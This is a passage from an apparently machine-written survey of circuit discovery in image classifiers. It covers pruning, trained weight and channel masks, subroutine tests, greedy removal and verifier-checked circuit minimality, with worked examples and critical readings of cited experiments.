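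Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, changed the method to prune positive and negative connections separately, so that the circuit keeps a balance of excitation and inhibition. They also decide how much to prune in each layer by a marginal-loss metric, roughly the extra error from pruning a little more in that layer. The 1,000 new circuits need 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the unpruned network. If a circuit is meant to do what the network does, an excess of 2% is much better than one of 88%, assuming that the two figures measure accuracy in the same way.

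*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (2026) gives independent support for treating the signs separately. It reports that in image networks positive weights emphasise objects while negative weights carry context, so a method that discards one sign first would remove one kind of information before the other.

The 6% is an average over layers that differ widely. The circuits keep about 93% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer but only 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer, and circuits for different categories overlap less and less in later layers. Since the fully connected layers hold about 96% of AlexNet's weights, the overall figure mostly describes them. Such a circuit keeps most of the early filters, so a diagram of it would look nothing like the 13 kernels of conv3:56. Cross-Layer Attribution could not produce such an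 uneven circuit because it picks the same number of channels in every layer, which Rajaram and colleagues call its primary limitation.

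## Training a mask on a frozen network

Training a mask tests a network's parts in combination, whereas a saliency score rates each part separately, usually with most of the network still in place. The researcher freezes the network's weights, attaches an adjustable gate to each part, and uses gradient descent to search for a small set of open gates that preserves the behaviour when all the others are shut. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in language models, masks trained this way gave smaller circuits than keeping the parts with the highest gradient scores. The size of that advantage in convolutional classifiers is less clear.

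Gradient descent can't train a binary mask directly, because it relies on how the loss responds to small changes, and a gate that is either 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. Controlling the gate with an adjustable number $l$, so that it is open (1) when $l$ is above zero and closed (0) otherwise, doesn't solve this. Moving $l$ from 2 to 1.9 leaves the gate open and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At $l = 0$ the gate jumps and the gradient is undefined. A penalty on the number of open gates has the same problem, since the count also changes in jumps.

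### A probability for every weight

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, replace each switch with a probability. Every weight $w_i$ gets a logit $l_i$, which can be any real number, and the weight stays in the network with probability $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2.2 means 90%. At each training step they draw a random mask from these probabilities, using two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight:

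$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log\left(\log U_1 / \log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. All the randomness is in $U_1$ and $U_2$, so once they are drawn, $s_i$ is a smooth function of the logit and has a gradient. The temperature $\tau$ does not affect how often a weight is kept, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

The value $s_i$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weight by it would rescale the weight, and a mask that can rescale weights can build a function the network never had. They therefore round it:

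$$b_i = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i\right]_{\text{stop}} + s_i$$

In the forward pass, the two $s_i$ terms cancel and $b_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient is the one $s_i$ would have had without rounding. This method, called the straight-through estimator, gives a biased gradient because it ignores the rounding. Csordás and colleagues argue that the errors don't build up, since the mask acts directly on the weights and any path back to a logit passes through only one rounding step.

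The logits then minimise the loss on the chosen task plus a penalty:

$$\min_{l}\; \mathcal{L}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad M_i = \mathbb{1}_{\sigma(l_i) > 0.5}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own gate, and $M$ is the final, deterministic mask. The penalty lowers every logit at the same rate $\alpha$, so a weight is kept only if the task loss raises its logit enough to offset the penalty. To make the gradients less noisy, they usually draw at least four masks per step and apply each to a different part of the batch.

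### One weight through one update

Suppose a weight of 0.5 starts with a 90% chance of being kept, so its logit is 2.197. The table shows how the logit is updated under two possible draws. In both, suppose the loss rises by 0.4 for each unit added to the gated weight, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the update is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

| | Weight kept | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|
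| $U_1$, $U_2$ | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.02, 0.9 |
| $s$ | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| $b$, and the weight the network uses | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Slope of $s$ with respect to the logit, $s(1-s)$ | 0.164 | 0.157 |
| Gradient from the loss, $0.4 \times 0.5 \times$ slope | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gradient including the penalty | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| New logit | 2.154 | 2.156 |
| New chance of being kept | 89.6% | 89.6% |

After enough such updates, the logit falls below zero and the final mask drops the weight. If the loss had fallen by 0.4 instead, the gradient would have been $-0.033 + 0.01 = -0.023$ and the logit would have risen. The weight gets a gradient even on the draw that removes it, so it can recover later, as pruned weights can in FORCE.

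The product $0.4 \times 0.5$ in the table is the weight times its gradient, which is the SNIP score before taking the absolute value. Training a mask therefore amounts to recomputing a SNIP-like score thousands of times, each time in a differently pruned network. Unlike SNIP, mask training keeps the sign, so it removes weights that hurt the task, which is one way a circuit can become more accurate than the network it came from.

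### Hard concrete gates and continuous sparsification

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, do without the rounding trick. Their hard concrete gate uses the same kind of noise as the Gumbel-sigmoid, then stretches the result a little beyond 0 and 1 and clips off the ends:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log a}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma\right)\right)$$

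In this formula $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\log a$ plays the part of the logit, and $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are the stretched ends, for example $-0.1$ and $1.1$. With $\log a = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gate is exactly 0 on 23% of draws, exactly 1 on another 23%, and somewhere in between on the rest. The penalty is the probability that the gate is above zero, which has a smooth formula:

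$$P(z > 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log a - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

The network computes with gate values between 0 and 1, so the gradient is the true gradient of what it computed. But when a draw clips the gate to 0 or 1, the gate gets no gradient from the loss.

After training, Louizos and colleagues set the gate to $\min(1, \max(0, \sigma(\log a)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma))$, which need not be 0 or 1. At $\log a = 0$ it is 0.5, and the part stays in the network at half strength. That is fine for compressing a network, but a circuit's parts are supposed to keep their trained values. Rounding any gates between 0 and 1 fixes this, but the circuit being tested is then slightly different from the one that was trained.

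*Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) removes the noise. Each gate is $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is trainable and $\beta$ grows exponentially from 1 during training. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses a final $\beta$ of 200. With that schedule, a gate with $s = 0.05$ starts at 0.51, reaches 0.67 halfway through training and ends at 0.99995, while a gate with $s = -0.05$ ends at 0.00005. The final mask keeps whatever has a positive $s$.

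Savarese and colleagues argue that random masks make the network's output vary from one pass to the next, and they cite a failed attempt to sparsify a residual network with hard concrete gates, in which accuracy fell to chance. In their own method, any gate clearly on one side of zero stops receiving a useful gradient as $\beta$ grows, so choices made early in training tend to persist. The researcher also can't set the final number of parts directly, whereas pruning by score lets them choose $k$.

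Their comparisons favour continuous sparsification, but they trained the weights along with the mask, so the results are weak evidence about which method finds the better circuit in a frozen network. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) provides a software toolkit that includes both methods and a weight-size baseline and supports ResNets, so a direct comparison would not be hard to run.

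### The penalty and the starting point

The penalty strength $\alpha$ determines how large each circuit is, and therefore how much two circuits appear to share. If $\alpha$ is too low, masks for different tasks keep many weights that neither task needs, so the tasks look more entangled than they are. Setting it too high makes the mask discard essential weights. Csordás and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the network's full task. They raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network has, for example, more than 95% of its original performance. On an arithmetic network, the results were not very sensitive to the exact value.

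They start every weight at a keep-probability of 0.9. The first masks remove about a tenth of the weights, which presumably leaves the network working well enough for its gradients to be useful. The starting probabilities can also change which weights end up in a circuit. In one experiment, they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and learned masks and new weights together. Normally, the tasks shared few weights while the network still had unused ones. When the masks started at 0.88 for weights already in use and 0.27 for new ones, sharing in the later layers rose significantly.

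The final threshold can remove every one of a group of redundant weights, even if the network needs one of them. Suppose ten weights are interchangeable and the network needs any one of them. If each has a keep-probability of 0.3, at least one survives in 97% of random masks, so training goes well. The threshold then removes all ten because each is below it. Csordás and colleagues found that thresholding deleted an entire input layer of a language network. They had to shrink the layer to avoid this.

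*Break It Down* fixed the penalty at $10^{-8}$ and searched over four starting values of $s$, from $-0.05$ to 0.1. Its ResNet50 circuits contained between 0.4% and 42% of the weights under the mask. These percentages reflect the settings as much as the number of weights a task needs.

Masks can be very repeatable when the settings are held fixed. Csordás and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, picked ten random pairs of classes for each, and trained two masks per pair. The two masks had an average intersection over union of 93%. Two random masks would overlap that much only if each kept around 96% of the weights, but in most of the networks the team examined, the masks removed far more weights than they kept.

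### Leaving one class out of CIFAR-10

The main image experiment by Csordás and colleagues asks whether a classifier has weights that serve only one class. Their basic network has four convolutional layers, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels, followed by a layer that turns the 256 channel averages into ten class scores. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the network on all ten classes and freeze it.
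2. Train a control mask on all ten classes, which removes weights that no class needs.
3. Train ten more masks, each on data with one class left out. Weights that only the missing class needs should disappear.
4. Run each masked network on validation images from all ten classes, and compare its confusion matrix with the control's. A confusion matrix counts how often the network assigns images of each class to each possible answer.

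In step 3, the output layer keeps the control mask. Otherwise the mask could just remove the connections to the missing class's output, which would reveal nothing about the features in earlier layers.

Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class, while the other classes lost little, which may just be noise from sampling the masks. In a ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% validation accuracy, some classes lost almost all their accuracy. When the small network was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, its drops in accuracy were roughly 30 to 40% smaller. This suggests that dropout makes a network rely more on class-specific weights.

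The confusion matrices show how the networks classified images of a class after its weights were removed. They tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, and Csordás and colleagues point to the blue background that all three share. They labelled cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and removing the weights for one improved accuracy on the other. They also confused trucks with cars, probably because both have tyres and appear on roads. The pattern was similar in all three networks, so it seems to come more from the data than from the architecture.

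Csordás and colleagues conclude that the feature detectors depend heavily on weights exclusive to one class. The size of the drop may exaggerate this dependence. When a mask is trained without airplanes, "airplane" is never the correct answer, so anything that lowers the airplane score reduces the loss. For example, training might remove a weight that responds to blue backgrounds because it raises the bird score a little but the airplane score a lot. Fixing the output layer prevents the easiest way of suppressing the missing class, but the optimiser can still suppress it through earlier layers.

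The interpretation of the confusion matrices has a similar problem. When the airplane score drops, the network assigns each airplane image to the class with the next-highest score. This shows which classes had similar scores for the image, but not that they share weights. The blue background is a plausible guess, but the experiment did not test it.

### Inverting the mask

Inverting a task's mask is a more direct way to check whether the weights it keeps are exclusive to that task. The inverted mask removes those weights and keeps the rest. If the removed weights served only that task, the network should now fail at it and still perform the others.

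Csordás and colleagues tried this on arithmetic, where they could control how much two tasks had in common. One fully connected network computed $a+b$ and $c+d$ using separate inputs and outputs. Inverting the mask for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 20% but left the second at 94%. Another network used the same inputs and outputs to either add or multiply two numbers. Inverting its multiplication mask reduced accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition.

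The test works only when two tasks use disjoint weights. The multiplication mask contains every weight that multiplication needs, including those it shares with addition, and inverting the mask removes them all. Addition may have had many weights of its own, but they were useless without the shared ones. An image classifier would have this problem badly, because its early layers contain edge and colour detectors that serve almost every class. Leaving a class out of the training data avoids the problem, because the shared weights stay as long as the other nine classes need them.

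Redundancy can make the test misleading in the opposite direction. Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers of the two-sum networks, leaving the input and output layers whole. Accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The hidden layers evidently held spare subnetworks that could also compute that sum, so the mask had isolated only one of the network's ways of adding.

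### Tasks made of two subroutines

*Break It Down* applies the same reasoning to image networks whose task has two known parts. Each example has four images of simple shapes, three of which follow a rule, and the network must pick the odd one out. The rule Inside-Contact, for instance, requires one shape to be inside the other and touching it. Two other rules involve the number of shapes. Lepori and colleagues call the two parts of a rule subroutines and ask whether a network trained on the combined rule computes them in separate sets of weights.

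To find the circuit for "inside", they freeze the network and train a mask on examples where the odd image is the only one without a shape inside another, whether or not the shapes touch. They then use two test sets, one where the odd image breaks only the inside condition and one where it breaks only the contact condition. The circuit should do better on the first set, and the network without the circuit should do better on the second.

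In ResNet50, the circuits for every subroutine passed the first half of the test, but training the mask rewarded exactly this result, since contact was irrelevant to the right answer. Removing the circuit is the harder test, and its results were mixed. The table shows whether accuracy on the two test sets differed at the 5% significance level after the circuit was removed, for ResNet50 and a wider version.

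| Rule | Circuit removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | No | Yes |
| Inside-Number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside-Number | Number | Yes | No |
| Number-Contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| Number-Contact | Number | No | No |

ResNet50 separated both subroutines of Inside-Number, neither subroutine of Inside-Contact, and only the contact subroutine of Number-Contact. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network trained on Number-Contact computes contact in a small module and number more diffusely. For the three subroutines that were not separated, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of masks on randomly initialised networks. A lack of data may partly explain the Inside-Contact failures, since one of the three ResNet50s trained on that task reached only 76% accuracy.

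The paper describes the Wide ResNet50 results as largely reproducing those from ResNet50, which seems generous. Inside-Number was the clearest success in ResNet50, but in the wider network neither of its subroutines was significant at the 5% level. With only three networks per rule, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Their choice of settings makes the failures more convincing than the successes. For each network and subroutine, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first layer to mask. Among the combinations whose circuit reached 90% accuracy on its own task, they chose the one where removing the circuit best separated the subroutines on validation data. Half of the ResNet50 cases failed even though this selection favoured success. In all the ResNet50 successes, the chosen masks covered only the last one or two of the network's four stages. These successes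 are evidence of some separation between the subroutines in the late stages, but provide little evidence about the earlier ones.

Lepori and colleagues also measured the overlap between circuits in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number. Three runs of the inside mask had an intersection over union of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three runs of the number mask scored between 0.13 and 0.52, so there seem to be several quite different circuits for number in the same network. The overlap between inside and number was lower, from 0.03 to 0.32, which they take as further evidence of modularity. But that comparison used only the weights common to all three runs of each mask, and the number runs shared so few weights that this alone would keep the overlap low.

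A circuit may perform a subroutine well but not in the intended way. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) found a masked translation network that got 91% of new sentence structures right, compared with 47% for the full network. However, the masked network relied partly on something other than syntax.

### One mask for each class

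Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, trained one mask for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. Their gates act on whole channels, and the target is the full network's own output. Let $p$ be the full network's score for class $c$ on some image, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ the same quantity for the masked network. The loss is

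$$-\,p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) + \text{a penalty on the size of the gates}$$

which is smallest, for a given size, when $q$ equals $p$. If the full network is unsure whether an image shows a husky, the husky circuit should be unsure as well. This is closer to faithfulness than rewarding the correct label, since copying the network's mistakes also lowers the loss.

The choice of images trains the circuit to be somewhat specific to its class. Each epoch uses 1,000 images of the class and 1,000 drawn at random from the other 999 classes, so a circuit that classified every image as a husky would do badly. However, each of the other classes contributes only about one image per epoch, and training lasts five epochs. A husky circuit would be trained on perhaps five malamute images, which would do little to teach it to tell the two breeds apart.

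Wang and colleagues state that the circuits' predictions are comparable to the full network's, but they give no accuracy on the other classes and do not remove a circuit to see which classes lose accuracy. When they grouped the 1,000 circuits by the channels each used, classes with related meanings tended to end up together, such as French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog. One group contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which have little in common except probably sea and sky. Like the airplanes and ships in CIFAR-10, this hints that a class circuit may include the usual background along with the object.

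Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to locate objects. They took six standard methods for tracing a class score back to the pixels the network responded to, and ran them on the full networks and on the class circuits. The circuits gave lower localisation error in 16 of 18 comparisons. For the simplest method on ResNet50, error fell from 49.2% to 41.6%. This suggests that the masks remove channels that respond to other things in the picture. However, a circuit can locate an object correctly without computing the class score in the same way as the full network.

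More recent work uses the same basic method. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, the source of the cat circuit that scored 100% on cats, also trains channel gates on a frozen network, with a penalty on the number of open gates. Each mask takes only 300 optimisation steps. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* still uses Gumbel-sigmoid masks, but on speech networks, and adds a loss term that rewards poor performance by the rest of the network. This makes necessity part of the search, whereas Csordás and colleagues tested for it afterwards. A similar term could be added for image classifiers, but it would be hard to satisfy without including most of the shared early layers in the circuit.

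### Masking the image instead

*EXP-CAM* masks the image and leaves the network intact. For each image, it trains a small auxiliary network to choose which pixels to keep. The loss rewards a small, compact region that gives the same predicted class as the full image and similar activations in each layer. The method also replaces the discarded pixels with random noise and penalises any change in the prediction, so that the remaining pixels must be enough on their own. It then looks for a circuit by ranking channels by their activation on the masked image.

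One of its examples is a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss mountain dog, classified by ResNet-18. Keeping about 5% of the pixels preserved the label and raised the network's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. Masks like this can show what a classifier relies on. In another dog picture, the mask kept the leash as well as the dog, which suggests that the network had learnt to associate the two.

The evidence for the circuit itself is much weaker. The pixel mask shows that the whole network can make its prediction from part of the image. Every channel was still running, so the mask does not show that the circuit alone is sufficient. *EXP-CAM* describes its circuits as sufficient for the prediction, but it never switches off the other channels to check.

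The result also applies to only one image, whereas the gates of Wang and colleagues have to work for a thousand images of a class. Its size depends on loss weights that *EXP-CAM* sets by hand for each image. With the same classifier, the weight on keeping the region small was 15 for a house finch and 80 for a window shade. Two circuits from different images might therefore differ because the network processed the images differently or because the masks were tuned differently.

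## Removing parts one at a time, with proofs of agreement

Greedy removal tests directly whether each part can be deleted, instead of estimating this as saliency scores and trained masks do. It starts with the whole network and goes through the parts in a fixed order, deleting each one and comparing the remaining network's output with the full network's. If the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the part stays out permanently. Otherwise it goes back in. The parts left at the end form the circuit.

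Greedy removal needs one test per part, which is practical for the 72 filters of a small classifier but not for the millions of weights in AlexNet. Its advantage is that it tests each part in the network left by earlier removals, so redundant parts can't all be removed together. It would keep one of ten interchangeable weights, while a thresholded mask might delete all ten.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models with an algorithm called ACDC, which removes connections between components and tests how much each removal adds to the error so far. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would all pass, though together they would add 0.9. Hadad and colleagues, who work on image networks, compare every candidate circuit with the full network, so the total error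 never exceeds the tolerance.

### The order of visits

Suppose three channels add 1, 1 and 2 to a class score, and the tolerance is 2. If the search tries the channel that adds 2 first, it deletes that channel and can delete nothing more, so the circuit consists of the other two. If it tries those two first, it deletes both and keeps the channel that adds 2. The two circuits share no channels, and one is twice the size of the other.

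Redundancy has the same effect even when the tolerance is zero. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer containing an OR gate, a unit that either of two inputs can switch on. ACDC deleted whichever input it visited first, because the second could still switch the unit on, and then had to keep the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one of each OR gate's input connections, and it can be any of them. A network with ten two-input OR gates could therefore have 1,024 equally small circuits, and the one ACDC returned would depend on the order in which it visited the inputs.

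ACDC works backwards from the output. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the usual order of the attention heads within each layer. Hadad and colleagues also start with the last layer, and take the filters within each layer in numerical order. That numbering is arbitrary, so their circuits are partly arbitrary too.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit from which nothing more can go sounds like the smallest possible one, but it may be far from it. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network built on XOR, written $\oplus$, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes:

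$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals $x_2$ because equal nodes cancel in pairs. Removing a node sets it to 0, and a circuit agrees with the network if it outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 agree. The last column counts how many of those 16 are minimal in each sense.

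| Kind of minimality | What must break agreement | Example | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | Using fewer nodes, whichever they are | $\{v_1\}$ | 1 |

The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ changes the output to 0, but it is not locally minimal because removing $v_6$ has no effect. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is locally minimal because removing any one node changes the output. For example, removing $v_2$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$. It is not subset-minimal, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, and removing both leaves $v_1$, which agrees with the full network. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither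 node does this alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, although it is twice as large as $\{v_1\}$.

Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes breaks agreement. It therefore better illustrates how greedy removal gets stuck. The search deletes only $v_6$, whatever order it visits the nodes in, and returns five nodes when one would be enough.

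The same problem can arise outside logic gates. If one channel adds an amount to a score and another subtracts the same amount, removing either one alone changes the score, but removing both does not.

Stronger kinds of minimality take more tests to guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality and use binary search to find a quasi-minimal circuit. They remove the first half of the parts, then a larger share if the output is preserved or a smaller one if it isn't, until they find a single part whose removal breaks the circuit. For 72 filters, this takes about seven tests, while one greedy pass takes 72. A part kept early in the pass may become removable later, so guaranteeing local minimality means repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed, which could take up to 2,628 tests. None of these procedures guarantees subset-minimality. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that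 ACDC gives interesting results in some cases partly because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many parts that don't matter.

### Agreement over a range

So far, agreement has meant agreement on some list of example images. Hadad and colleagues strengthen it in two ways. They call a circuit $C$ input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output $f_G$ for every image close to the examples:

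$$\left| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_j$ is an example image, and the condition on $z$ means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The removed parts $\overline{C}$ keep the fixed values $\alpha$, which are zero in the experiments.

The second guarantee holds the image still and varies the replacement values. Let $h_{\overline{C}}(z)$ be the activations of the removed parts when the full network runs on $z$. A circuit is patching-robust if

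$$\left| f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C} = h_{\overline{C}}(z)) - f_G(x_j) \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The circuit must then agree with the full network for every combination of values that the removed parts could take on images near the original. This addresses the objection to setting removed parts to zero, a value the network may never produce, but it doesn't cover values from very different images.

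The main classification experiments compare only the scores for the correct class. A proof that the cat score hardly changes does not show that it is still the highest score. In the three-channel example, the circuit $\{a, s\}$ would pass this test even with a tolerance of zero, although it misclassifies the dog.

### Joining the network to its circuit

Sampling cannot establish either guarantee, because even a tiny neighbourhood contains too many images to test them all. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a range. Their verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, passes upper and lower bounds through the network from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose to decide whether the statement holds, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

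A verifier normally examines one network, and agreement is a relation between two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. For input robustness:

1. Copy the circuit and fix its removed parts at zero.
2. Feed the same image to the full network and to the copy.
3. Put their outputs side by side, and ask the verifier whether any image in the neighbourhood drives the two scores more than $\delta$ apart.

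In the joined network, the full network and the circuit receive the same image, so the verifier can bound the gap between their scores more tightly than it could by bounding each score separately. Suppose the full network's score ranges from 3 to 7 over the neighbourhood and the circuit's from 2 to 6. Separate bounds would allow a gap as large as 5, even if the circuit's score were exactly 1 lower on every image.

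For patching robustness, the circuit runs on the original image and the full network runs on an altered version. Extra connections copy the full network's activations for the removed parts into the circuit. The verifier varies only the altered image and checks that the circuit's score stays within $\delta$ of the full network's score on the original.

Greedy removal then proceeds as before, except that the verifier tries to prove agreement each time a part is considered for removal. If the verifier runs out of time, the part has to stay for the guarantee to hold, so a slow verifier can leave a circuit larger than necessary.

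### When adding parts can't break agreement

In the XOR network, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ agrees with the full network, but adding $v_3$ breaks the agreement. Greedy removal gets stuck because of cases like this. A test of agreement is monotonic if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. If it didn't, the final circuit would contain a smaller one that also passed. When the search tried deleting a part that is in the final circuit but not in the smaller one, the remaining network still contained the smaller circuit, so it would have passed and the part would have been deleted.

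Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under two conditions when the circuit must tolerate changes to the image and the replacement values at once. First, the replacement values must come from a neighbourhood at least as large as the image's. Second, if some activations are taken from one image in that neighbourhood and the rest from another, there must be a single image there that could produce the same combination. A part returned to the circuit takes its true value for the current image, while the parts still outside keep their replacement values. Under the two conditions, the smaller circuit has already passed with that combination, so the larger one passes too.

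The condition on mixtures is hard to meet because trained networks have many correlated channels. For example, two channels that detect nearly the same edge rise and fall together, so no image gives a high value in one and a low value in the other. When the condition fails, the proof of agreement still holds, but subset-minimality is no longer guaranteed.

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full network breaks agreement. Suppose a network needs part $p$ and at least one of $q$ and $r$. Its minimal blocking sets are $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$. With a monotonic test, every circuit that passes must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest sets that do so, $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$, are the smallest circuits. If the search has found only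 some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on circuit size.

They tried this on a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of verifier calls. In some runs the greedy circuit was as small as the calculated minimum, so greedy removal can reach the smallest possible size, if the test was monotonic in those runs. Binary search finished sooner but produced larger circuits.

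### Circuits checked only on samples

The main experiments use four networks:

- a network with 31 neurons for MNIST, the only one of the four without convolutions
- a residual network with 72 filters for CIFAR-10
- a network with 48 filters for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes
- a network with 8 filters for TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft from synthetic runway images and outputs a number instead of a class

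Each circuit comes from three test images on which the network was accurate. In the classification tasks, all three belong to the same class. One method checked agreement only on those images, while the other proved it for their neighbourhoods at every step. Hadad and colleagues found about 100 circuits per network with each method, then used the verifier to check whether the circuits were input-robust. Sizes and times are averages.

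| Network | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Sampled: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction, since the search and the final check apply the same test. The informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how many extra filters they need to avoid failing. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the sampled circuits disagreed with the network under at least one image change that was almost invisible to the eye. Fewer than three extra filters, on average, were enough to prevent this.

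Some of these failures may be mild. Greedy removal tends to use up most of its tolerance because it keeps deleting parts until removing any single remaining part would exceed the limit. With the CIFAR-10 tolerance of 2.0, a circuit whose score is off by 1.9 on the original image fails if the error grows by more than 0.1. The pass rates don't distinguish a final error of 2.1 from one of 10. A sampled search with a tolerance of 1.5, followed by a check at 2.0, would be a fairer comparison for the verified search and would still take under a second.

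The result also depends on which output the test compares. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a test closer to classification, in which the correct class had to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original margin. The share of sampled circuits that were robust rose from 19.2% to 73.0%, and the average size of the sampled circuits fell from 12.6 neurons to 5.2. The verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons under this test, more than twice the size of the sampled ones.

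Verification mostly adds to the sampled circuit and seldom replaces its parts. For the smallest MNIST neighbourhood, the sampled and verified circuits had an intersection over union of about 0.9, and the verified circuits had 2.6 more neurons on average. One example from CIFAR-10 suggests what an extra part might do. In a slightly altered photograph of a bird, much of the alteration lay beneath the bird. The verified circuit had one additional first-layer filter, which was the only first-layer filter in either circuit to respond strongly and positively there. Hadad and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not test whether that filter made the circuit robust.

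### Changing the replacement value

In the patching experiments, Hadad and colleagues tested whether a circuit found with one replacement value still works with others. They ran greedy removal with zeros and again with each part's mean over 100 training images. They then used the verifier to test the resulting circuits against all the values that the removed parts could take on nearby images.

| Network | Zero ablation: size, robust | Mean ablation: size, robust | Verified: size | Checks that timed out |
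|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 31% |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12% |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 2% |

The verified circuits were again robust in every case. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the circuits that matched the network when the removed filters were set to zero failed for some other value, as did two thirds of those that matched it when the filters were set to their means. Mean ablation did better than zero ablation on only two of the four networks, although it is supposed to be the gentler choice. The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31% of checks that timed out, and the true rates could be quite different if those were mostly passes or mostly failures. The CIFAR-10 circuits also kept about 65 of the 72 filters, because the tolerance was 0.1, a twentieth of the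 one used for input changes.

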